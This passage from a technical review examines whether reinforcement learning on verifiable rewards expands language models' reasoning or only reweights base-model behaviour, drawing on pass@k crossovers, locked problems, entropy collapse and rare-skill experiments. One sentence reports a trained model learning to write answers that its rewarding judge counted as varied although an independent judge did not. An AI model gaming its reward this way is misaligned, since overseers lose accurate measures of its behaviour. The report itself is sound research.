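The hand check shows that most of the base model's rare successes on these tests were genuine. It is too small to show which model would lead on the hardest problems if only sound solutions counted, because the comparison there is five problems against four. Programming is a cleaner test, since a guess will almost never pass a full set of test cases, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves there.

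They also argued that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

The researchers took two AIME problems, collected 16 answers to each from both models, and measured the base model's perplexity on all of them. Perplexity is higher when a text is more surprising to the model, and a perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. The perplexities of the trained model's answers were in the low end of the range for the base model's own answers.

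This is weak evidence, both because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity averages over the whole answer, so it can hide the step that matters. Suppose the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by less than 1%, yet it could make the solution 10,000 times rarer. Low perplexity therefore shows that the trained model writes in the base model's usual style, but not that the base model would find the solution in any practical number of attempts.

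### Gains and losses at 1,024 attempts

Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts per problem and found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1,024 in some cases and lowered it in others. They trained models from two families, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The table gives pass@1,024 on six tests. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems, and BoxNet is a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles.

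| Test | Qwen base | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma base | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
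| BoxNet | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The trained model trails the base model in 11 of the 18 comparisons and leads in seven, but most of the differences are too small to mean much. Training Qwen on mathematics lowered its 2024 AIME score because it no longer solved two problems that the base model had solved in 1,024 attempts, one three times and the other once. Training raised the 2025 score because the model solved two new problems, one 24 times and the other once. Blind guessing at an AIME answer would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, so the two changes that depend on a single correct answer may be luck.

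On CodeContests, the Qwen model trained on mathematics and code failed 22 problems that the base model solved, and solved 12 that the base model failed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. GPQA questions have four answer options, so random guessing would find the right answer to 99% of them within 16 attempts. The base model's perfect score there measures how freely it varies its answers, and the trained models' lower scores mean that they stuck to a wrong option on a few questions.

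The gains on BoxNet, a task unlike the training problems, were much larger than the other changes. Training Qwen on mathematics alone raised its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51% and its accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9%, and adding code to the training raised pass@1,024 to 67%. Gemma's pass@1,024 also rose, although its accuracy fell slightly.

Whether the trained model's successes amount to a new ability depends on how rare they were before training. The Qwen base model's pass@k on BoxNet rose four points between 256 and 1,024 attempts. If it kept gaining four points with every fourfold increase, it would need about 400,000 attempts to reach 51%. Training would then have made some solutions hundreds of times likelier, which it can do by reweighting what the base model already produces. The gains were shrinking, though, so the true number is probably higher. A base model may also fail a puzzle because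 it doesn't write its answer in the required form, and training could fix that without improving its reasoning. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because it had already learned to follow instructions.

The base model therefore tends to do better in this comparison where it already solves most problems, and the trained model tends to do better where the base model rarely succeeds. Cheng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and add that the mix of training problems can reverse the result, as it did on CodeContests.

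### When a crossover is more than noise

All of these comparisons involve differences of a few points between two noisy curves. In September 2026, Yang asked how many published crossovers would pass a proper statistical test. Researchers who reported uncertainty at all usually drew an error bar at each k, which Yang argues cannot establish a crossing.

Pass@100 and pass@101 are computed from the same saved answers, so a sample that happens to favour the base model at one value of k will also favour it at neighbouring values. If the trained model scores slightly below the base model at every k from 50 to 128, those 79 results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 79 independent ones. A crossover also requires the trained model to be ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one, and separate error bars at each k do not give the chance that this combined claim is wrong.

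Yang's method treats the whole curve as one object:

1. For each problem and each k, subtract the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's.
2. Average these differences over all problems to get a difference curve.
3. Perturb the curve 4,000 times by giving every problem a random weight, using the same weight for that problem at every k.
4. From the spread of the perturbed curves, build a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time.

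A crossover counts only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k.

Before applying the test, Yang found a different problem in the data. Evaluations cap the length of an answer, and an answer that hits the cap counts as wrong. Models that have not had reinforcement learning often write rambling answers, so a tight cap lowers their scores more. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, is an example. It started from a model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and Yang tested both on the same 1,000 problems under three caps.

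| Cap on answer length | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossing |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible crossing, not statistically supported |
| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported crossing |

The short cap hid the crossover by preventing the starting model from finishing. A cap can also put the trained models at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models hit the limit more often than the starting model and fell behind it at every k up to 64. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, they were ahead at one attempt, and no crossover passed the test.

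Yang then tested nine public RL-trained models under their usual caps of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B qualified. Its band dropped below zero at k = 114, by less than a tenth of a point, and it no longer qualified after a correction for running many tests. Yue and colleagues had analysed four of the nine models, including this one. The curves of all four crossed visibly, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but the other three did not qualify.

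These failures are only weak evidence that the crossovers were illusory. In Yang's simulations, the chance of detecting a loss as small as the one measured in ProRL, another of the nine, was 21%. For three of the four models from Yue and colleagues' paper, the estimated losses at 128 attempts were about two points, and Yang did not re-analyze the paper's 9-point difference on Minerva. Yang does show that most of the published curves cannot support the conclusions both sides have drawn from them. The remedy that takes the least compute is to test on more problems. With the same total number of answers, 4,000 problems at 128 attempts gave an 88% chance of detecting a loss like DeepScaleR's at the 16,000-token cap, while 1,000 problems at 512 attempts gave 49%.

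For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems and removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. Yang allowed 32,000 tokens and decided how to analyze the results before sampling 128 answers to each problem. All four trained models started from models that had learned to imitate R1. One of the trained models was ProRL, whose developers claim that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

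| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Solved only by the starting model | Solved only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion parameters) | +7.6 points | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL (1.5 billion) | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason (7 billion) | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

(The last column follows from the others, because the lead at 128 attempts equals the problems gained minus the problems lost, divided by 1,060.)

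Each 1.5-billion-parameter model fell below its starting model at between about 11 and 63 attempts. Neither 7-billion-parameter model clearly did so within 128 attempts, though either might with more. With only two models of each size, all trained differently, we can't tell whether size caused the difference. The results do show that not every RL-trained model loses to its starting model within a hundred or so attempts.

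### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

Yang also looked at which problems cause the loss. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang calls a problem locked if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. Locked problems make up 3.1% of the 1,060 problems for both DeepScaleR and ProRL, and about 2% in the other cases where the curves crossed.

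More than 99% of the trained models' answers to these problems ended normally with a definite result, so the models were not being cut off by the length limit. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, a single wrong result accounted for 51% to 58% of answers, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that had not locked. In half the cases, that result was also the starting model's most common mistake, as we would expect from the earlier calculation with two equally difficult problems.

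Yang tested whether ProRL could solve nine of its locked problems when given the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model. With the first 128 tokens, it failed in all 288 attempts. With 2,048 tokens, it succeeded in 2% of attempts, and with 4,096, nearly the whole solution, in 17%. On one geometry problem, the trained model worked out the step that the correct answer requires, then reconsidered and returned to the usual wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

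The size of the locked group is less certain than its existence, because some problems get the label by chance. On 27 problems, the starting model succeeded exactly once in 128 attempts. If training had left the success rate at 1/128, the trained model would still have failed all 128 attempts on 37% of them, or about ten. DeepScaleR failed every attempt on 59% and ProRL on 44%, so luck alone could explain many of these cases. In an earlier test, ProRL had 22 locked problems out of 1,000. Yang drew 4,352 answers to each, and 13 still had no correct answer, so the firmly locked share is nearer 1% than 2%.

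Yang also reports that removing the locked problems eliminates every crossover. At the largest k it must, because a trained model that has lost no problems cannot solve fewer than the starting model. The more informative check removed an equal number of the hardest problems the starting model had solved, chosen without using the trained model's results. The curves for DeepScaleR and ProRL still crossed.

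Among the problems that the starting model solved once and the trained model still solved, the typical success rate rose sevenfold. This figure overstates the improvement because it leaves out problems the trained model no longer solved, but Yang's fitted models also show that success rates on hard problems rose on average. Yue and colleagues explain the crossover by saying that training concentrates on what the base model does well at the expense of everything else. That explanation seems too broad, because most hard problems became easier, although a few became practically impossible.

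### Training from one base model, tested to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in starting point, training problems and length of training. To remove these differences, Yang trained five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Yang trained four with GRPO for 100 updates, with 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem or a weaker penalty for departing from the base model, and the fifth to imitate 1,405 written solutions. Yang then tested all five on 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

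GRPO with groups of eight raised accuracy by 23 points, and imitation raised it by 12. But all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem, and at 4,096 attempts they still trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The imitation-trained model never fell behind the base model and was 24 problems ahead at 4,096 attempts.

The GRPO models fall behind the base model by at most 0.6 points. Yang's band supports a crossover for only one of the four, and at 4,096 attempts all four bands include zero. The imitation model's 0.8-point lead is the only difference at that number of attempts that Yang's test clearly supports.

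Yue and colleagues had reported a larger contrast of the same kind. They compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with two further-trained versions, one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The version trained on R1's solutions clearly beat the base model at every number of attempts. A small model can therefore gain abilities that its pretraining did not give it, so the base model's best-of-many score does not limit what the network can learn. But R1 acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning on a far larger base model, and the experiment cannot show whether that training created the skill or drew it out.

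The deep sampling also showed that small samples predict large ones poorly. Yang's model, fitted to 256 attempts per problem, located the first GRPO crossings fairly well. But it predicted that at 4,096 attempts the imitation model would be behind the base model and one GRPO model would be ahead of it, and the opposite happened in both cases. A problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 and one with a rate of one in 100,000 will both usually show no success in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, a language model would almost certainly solve the first but would have only a 4% chance of solving the second.

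### What the comparison adds to a compute curve

Pass@k curves can convert a trained model's accuracy into the number of attempts its base model needs to match it. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics and code scored 44% in a single attempt, about what its base model achieves in ten. One attempt by the trained model matched about 12 by the base model on the 2025 exam, about seven on MATH500 and about four on CodeContests. These numbers are far below 256 attempts, the level Yue and colleagues used to mark the limit of a model's ability. In this range, accuracy should rise with training whether reinforcement learning can improve models without limit or only draws out what pretraining put there.

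These studies also used modest amounts of training. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000 answers and Cheng and colleagues' 200-step runs about 1.6 million, whereas R1-Zero, a far larger model, was trained with about 5.3 million. Nobody has published pass@k at large k along a run like Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hours, or for o1 or o3. Only the 450-step run has both accuracy and the best-of-many score measured at several points in training, and the best-of-many score fell slowly as accuracy rose. DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps as Yang's controlled models, and their base models overtook them after tens of attempts instead of about 200. This fits the idea that coverage shrinks as compute grows, but the models also had different starting points and were trained on different problems.

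The size of the losses matters more for a compute curve than their direction. If 3% of problems lock at zero, they can lower eventual accuracy by at most 3 points. GRPO would struggle to recover them with more compute, because they no longer give it a training signal. But Khatri and colleagues' runs levelled off near 60% to 65%, so more than a third of attempts still failed. Locked problems on the scale Yang measured could explain only a small part of that shortfall.

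## Whether solutions become less varied

Pass@k at large k measures how many problems a model can still solve, but not how many ways it can solve them. If reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there, repeated reinforcement should narrow these ways to a few. Several studies report such a decline, but they measure three different things, and one can fall while another rises.

### Three measures that can disagree

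The easiest measure to record is next-token entropy, which shows how uncertain the next token is at each point in an answer. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂ + …)

averaged over all the tokens the model writes. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Counting distinct methods takes more work, because someone, usually another language model, has to sort many answers to each problem by approach. The number of reachable problems is what pass@k measures.

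A model can lose methods without its average entropy per token falling. Suppose a model chooses among three equally likely methods at a single token of a 1,000-token answer. The choice adds 1.10 nats to the entropy at that token, but only 0.0011 to the average. If training leaves only one method but makes the wording slightly more varied, the average can rise.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ProRL, the small model with prolonged training. Its next-token entropy was higher than its starting model's (0.52 against 0.44), but the entropy of its final answers over 32 attempts per question fell from 1.30 to 0.66, which is like going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. With far more attempts, ProRL solved 36 questions that the starting model had failed, but failed 163 that the starting model had solved.

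Training can also reduce the number of methods a model uses while increasing the number of problems it can solve. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and used a language model to group its correct solutions by approach. Among 16 correct solutions to a problem, the average number of approaches fell from 2.30 before training to 1.79 afterwards. On a separate set of olympiad problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 60.3% to 64.4%. The grouping agreed with human labels on 85% of solution pairs, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

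Lee and colleagues also found that common automatic measures of variety, such as word overlap, often count a reworded solution as a new approach. This weakens claims such as the one in *Back to Basics* (2026). That paper attributes its method's higher entropy to more varied reasoning, but it measures variety by word overlap and the similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning).

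### Entropy and the predicted ceiling

The most ambitious claim about variety is that it predicts where the scaling curve will stop. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics or code. Entropy fell towards zero as accuracy levelled off, and in each run the two followed a simple formula:

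R = b − a × exp(H)

Here R is accuracy, H is next-token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a. If entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while accuracy rises from 20% to 35%, then a = 0.50 and b = 1.03, so the run should stop improving at about 53%.

The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because any two quantities that both change quickly and then slowly will lie near a smooth curve when plotted against each other. On average, 76% of the gain in accuracy and 73% of the loss of entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The forecasts are stronger evidence, since Cui and colleagues used the first 36 steps to predict the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms also gave the same curve for the same model.

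They explain the fall in entropy by asking which tokens each update favours. To a first approximation,

change in H ≈ −(learning rate) × Cov(log p, advantage)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when tokens that were already likely tend to have the higher advantages. Take a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, where the entropy is 0.33. If training raises the likelier one to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If it raises the rarer one to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50.

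In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance, computed over whole answers, stayed positive throughout training. The updates therefore mostly reinforced what the model already favoured, as we would expect on the elicitation reading. But averaging over whole answers can hide a few rare tokens that mattered. Also, when training promotes a rare token, entropy rises only until that token is about as likely as its rivals, and falls after that.

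Since a few tokens had covariances far above the average, Cui and colleagues tried restraining only those. In each update, their Clip-Cov method leaves out 0.02% of tokens, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Average scores on seven tests rose from 38.6% to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 50.3% and 52.2% respectively for a 32-billion-parameter model. Answers also grew longer, which may account for some of the gain. Rewarding high entropy did not help.

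The remedies moved the plateau without changing the base model or the training problems, so pretraining did not set the ceiling in the formula. Cui and colleagues similarly attribute the ceiling to how entropy collapses in language models. They caution that the formula may not be universal because other groups had seen different entropy patterns.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped and then recovered, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended higher than in an ordinary run, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. The model therefore did not have to use up its entropy to improve.

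Jin and colleagues also computed rank correlations between entropy and accuracy. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy always rose as entropy fell. They found −0.89 on programming problems, but between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics tests. Some of their runs deliberately controlled entropy. The formula does not cover such runs, so it may still fit ordinary ones.

Part of the usual collapse in entropy comes from the algorithm's limits on how far one update can change a token's probability. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, the limit on increases lowers entropy, the limit on decreases raises it, and the first effect is larger at standard settings. When Jin and colleagues loosened the limit on increases from 20% to 28%, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing.

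### Counting distinct methods

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods used by Qwen3-14B-Base and the version trained on mathematics, taking 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions from six benchmarks. A language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped the answers by strategy. Two answers counted as using different methods if they represented the problem differently or differed in the key step, such as deriving a formula instead of searching every case. The number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training (95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.38 to 0.78). However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers (487 of 3,840) used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

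The fall in variety is well established, but its meaning is unclear because the count of methods includes those that led to wrong answers. A model that stops using a method that never works becomes less varied without losing any ability.

The 12.7% is weaker evidence of new methods than it seems, because 16 answers can miss methods the base model already uses. A method it uses 10% of the time will be missing from 19% of such samples, and one it uses 5% of the time from 44%. Suppose the base model uses one method 80% of the time and four others 5% each. Sixteen answers would then contain 3.24 methods on average, the same as the measured figure. In a second batch of 16 from the same model, an average of 8.8% of answers would use a method absent from the first. Sampling alone could explain much of the 12.7%, and a second batch from the base model would show how much.

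The shift is larger on one programming question, which asks for occurrences of one pattern that lie close to occurrences of another. All 16 base answers compared pairs of occurrences directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. The base model's true rate of using binary search on this question could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence, and multiplying the odds by 11 would be enough to raise that rate to 11 in 16. The base model also used binary search on another question from the same benchmark, so training seems to have made a known method more common on a question where the base model seldom or never used it.

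Lee and colleagues counted only correct solutions, so the decline in variety they found cannot come from the model discarding failed methods. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, did the same for a model that writes database queries, and they classified methods by the structure of the query instead of by a language model's judgment. After training with GRPO or one of three variants meant to preserve variety or coverage, accuracy roughly doubled from 25%. But in 128 attempts per question, the trained models produced only 34% to 39% of the correct query structures that the base model had produced.

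This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning removes methods that work, though it overstates the loss. If the base model uses a structure correctly 1% of the time and training leaves that rate unchanged, there is still a 28% chance that none of 128 new attempts will use it correctly. Some of the differences are also minor, since two query structures can express much the same idea.

Moussa and colleagues' own recipe reduced the loss of variety. Before training, they used the base model to collect correct queries with many different structures, and during training the model learned both from rewards and by imitating these queries. It kept 62% of the base model's structures. On the same database questions, the new recipe reached a pass@128 of 74.8%, against 73.7% for MaxRL, one of the variants, and 73.6% for the base model. Although it produced about 50% more correct structures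 than MaxRL, the added variety helped it solve few extra problems there. On a different collection of databases, however, its pass@128 was 93.2%, against at most 86.9% for the others.

Correct methods can disappear by chance during training. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), a theoretical analysis, predicts that under GRPO the shares of different correct methods drift at random, because GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage. If a method accounts for 5% of correct answers, a group with eight correct answers will leave it out 66% of the time, and reinforcing the others then lowers its share. The exact reweighting described earlier preserves the ratios between equally rewarded methods, but training on small samples does not.

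A model can use fewer methods across its answers while using more within each one. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning led to more reasoning chains that combine several approaches, especially in models that had seen more approaches beforehand. Cheng and colleagues classify an answer by the strategy that led to its conclusion, so if a model tried two methods and finished with the second, its answer would count as using one.

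### Variety along a training run

Wu and colleagues argue that current RLVR mostly keeps a model within its starting model's range. Each of the eight trained models they compared lost more questions than it gained. In the six language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

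On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems when given 8,192 attempts at each, and the model trained with ProRL solved 83.3%. Lucky guesses probably helped the starting model more, though, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false successes matter with that many attempts.

They also measured pass@256 every 30 steps while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

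| Step | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| 150 | 85.5% | 62.5% | 73.3% |
| 300 | 79.7% | 58.5% | 66.7% |

On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad problems, the loss grew with training. By step 30, the model had lost the ability to solve 22 problems and gained the ability to solve 13. By step 300, it had lost 61 and gained 5. The changes on AIME 2025 were only one or two problems out of 30. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the run is weak evidence of what pretraining supplied.

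Lee and colleagues tracked the number of approaches a language model used during a training run in which another language model rewarded it for using different ones. The number fell by 18% when counted by the model that gave the rewards, but by 38% when counted by a model that played no part in training. The trained model had learned to write answers that the rewarding model counted as different. *Poly-EPO* (2026) reports that a similar reward increased variety and widened coverage of the training problems, but it also relied on a language model to group the answers. Reports that a method preserved variety are therefore more convincing when the approaches are counted by a judge that was not used in training.

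### Why concentration fits both readings

Any learner that finds a better method will use the worse ones less. Suppose a model uses method A 60% of the time and method B 40%. Training might lead it to use A 95% of the time and B 5%, which only reweights methods it already had. Or it might discover a new method, C, and use that 95% of the time and A 5%. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.67 to 0.20 in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking which method the model now prefers. Moussa and colleagues found that trained models sometimes settled on a method that the base model had rarely used, so collapse does not always favour the base model's most common methods.

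Two patterns would be stronger evidence. One is the loss of correct methods that the model needs for other problems. If a model loses one of two methods that solve a problem, it can still solve that problem with the other, but it can no longer solve problems where only the lost method works. The locked problems and the falling pass@k in the last section may be examples, though they affected only a few percent of problems.

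The other is a loss of variety that comes before a plateau and helps cause it. *Select and Improve* (2026) shows that the methods a model knows can determine where it plateaus. In its experiments, models learned to solve arithmetic problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways, and then trained on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The models that knew only one way levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The model that knew both did better because training could select whichever suited the problem.

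In Cui and colleagues' runs, entropy and gains ran out at the same time, but this doesn't establish the cause, because both would also run out if the model had exhausted its useful training problems. Better evidence comes from the runs that kept entropy up, which reached higher scores, so the collapse in entropy probably contributed to the early plateaus. But a higher plateau doesn't necessarily reflect new abilities. With KL-Cov, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 21.8% to 36.8%, whereas in Yue and colleagues' tests a base model with only 7 billion parameters had solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once.

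## Problems the base model never solves

Reweighting can explain a gain on any problem that the base model sometimes solves, so the two readings differ most on problems it never solves. But researchers can only observe that the model failed on every attempt they sampled, and what they can conclude from that depends on the number of attempts.

### What a run of failures shows

A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

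p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The table's last column gives the chance that, at this highest rate, a group of 16 training attempts includes at least one success that reinforcement learning could amplify.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 16 training attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | over 99% |
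| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 4.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.07% | 1.2% |

A problem that the base model failed 128 times may therefore still give ordinary training a signal about once in three visits. Failing all eight attempts in a group, a common group size in training, is much weaker evidence that the model can't solve a problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a problem with a 5% success rate often produces no success in a group of eight (the chance is 66%), although the model would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

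Some failures also happen only because the cap on answer length is too tight, so *POPE* (2026) allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens when measuring which problems the base model could solve.

More attempts tighten the bound slowly. Pushing it below one in a million takes three million failures on a single problem. Pooling similar problems takes fewer attempts on each one. If a model fails 128 attempts at each of 100 problems of one type, those 12,800 failures mean its average success rate on the type is at most about 0.023%, although its rate on any single problem could be higher. The test is stronger if researchers invent the problem type, because it can't have appeared in the pretraining data.

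Researchers can also take a known correct solution and multiply the probabilities that the base model gives to its tokens. This gives a lower bound on the success rate, since other solutions count too. The bound is useful for very short answers, but a 1,000-token solution with an average perplexity of 1.3 has a probability of about 10^−114, even though the model may easily solve the problem with a differently worded solution.

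### How often a rare success must occur

When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run where the task was far beyond the base model and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Developers can avoid this by training on easier problems that need the same skill, giving partial credit, ordering problems so that each type prepares the model for the next, or supplying part of a solution as a hint, as Beliaev did.

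*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how rare a skill can be before ordinary training misses it, using small models pretrained from scratch on 9 million text games. In these games, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key fails twice, switching tools is usually the better choice. The researchers wrote all the pretraining games, so they could control how often the model had seen this switch, from one in 23 such decisions down to one in 23,000. They calculated the base model's exact probability of switching instead of estimating it from samples.

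When the model initially chose the switch in one of 23 decisions, it learned to use it in 9 of 10 GRPO runs with small groups. It learned this in none of the 90 runs where it initially chose the switch in one of 232 decisions or less often. Training even made the switch rarer, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

A single number, calculated from the base model before training, predicted which runs would succeed. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

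expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − q)^N]

Here q is the chance that one attempt switches and wins, and N is the number of attempts in the group. The model had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with 35 and a 90% chance with 80. With four to eight times the original compute, it learned the one-in-232 switch in 15 of 20 runs, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted. The skill had seemed unlearnable only because the original runs were too short.

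A model that learned to switch tools for one rule (a pairing of an obstacle with its usual tool) usually learned to switch for all nine rules tested. Of 210 runs, 53 taught the switch for all nine, 19 for only some, and 138 for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Practice on some problems can therefore lead to success on others that never gave a signal.

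The threshold of 35 applies only to this game and training recipe, and the models had at most 85 million parameters. Changing the learning rate or optimizer raised the threshold two- to threefold. The proportionality between a skill's rarity and the number of groups it needs will probably carry over better than the number 35. When q is small, a skill that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many groups, so each tenfold increase in compute lets training reach skills about ten times rarer. If each tenfold range of rarity contains equally many useful skills, scores would rise log-linearly, as they do under pure reweighting.

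### Long training on many tasks

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning goes beyond its starting model concerns ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for an unusually long time in 2025. To keep training from stalling, they periodically reset the reference model, the point from which the KL penalty measures how far training has moved. With a fixed reference, reweighting can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most exp(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Each reset restarts the penalty from the current model and allows another factor of exp(1/β), so a run with n resets could multiply the odds by up to exp((n + 1)/β). The resets therefore leave room for new abilities, but also for far more reweighting than an ordinary run allows.

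Liu and colleagues report that ProRL widened what the model could do on tasks where its starting model did badly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) say these tasks were two-dimensional letter puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. Other tests have been less favourable. ProRL was far more accurate than its starting model on Wu and colleagues' graph-colouring puzzles, but with enough attempts the starting model matched it there and overtook it on Yang's competition problems. Long training clearly makes models much more reliable where accuracy is low. The evidence that it brings new abilities is thin, and ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the limits of pretraining.

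### Programs learned after a long flat stretch

Large mixed training sets like ProRL's make it hard to tell which abilities are new, so Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a set of programming problems grouped into narrow families. Some families come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote their own puzzles, which pretraining text could not have contained.

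In the HAS family of problems, the model must write a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Training it with ordinary GRPO on 742 problems brought no improvement.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Incorrect programs could now earn different rewards, so a group could give a signal even if none of its programs was correct. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The researchers then went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model could solve the whole test set. The researchers call this "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period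 without visible progress.

This is the strongest evidence in this section for the open-ended reading. The pooled bound puts the starting model's average success rate on these problems at about 0.023% at most, so reaching 99% means multiplying the odds of success by more than 400,000. The model received no worked solutions, only test cases that gave partial credit.

The elicitation reading is still possible. The prompt explained the new language, and the starting model could already write programs that passed some tests. The gain may have come from making familiar steps reliable enough to complete the whole program, as in the long-chain example. DELTA can't exclude this because nobody measured how well the starting model carried out the individual steps.

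Partial credit did not work on a harder family, PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off while full successes stayed at zero. The researchers also gave two models the same basic training, then trained each on a different intermediate family of similar difficulty. The model trained on matching colour patterns went on to master HAS almost completely, while the one trained on reading colours as numbers levelled off at a low score. Reinforcement learning seems to need a path of related skills from what the model can already do to what it can't.

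### Combining known skills

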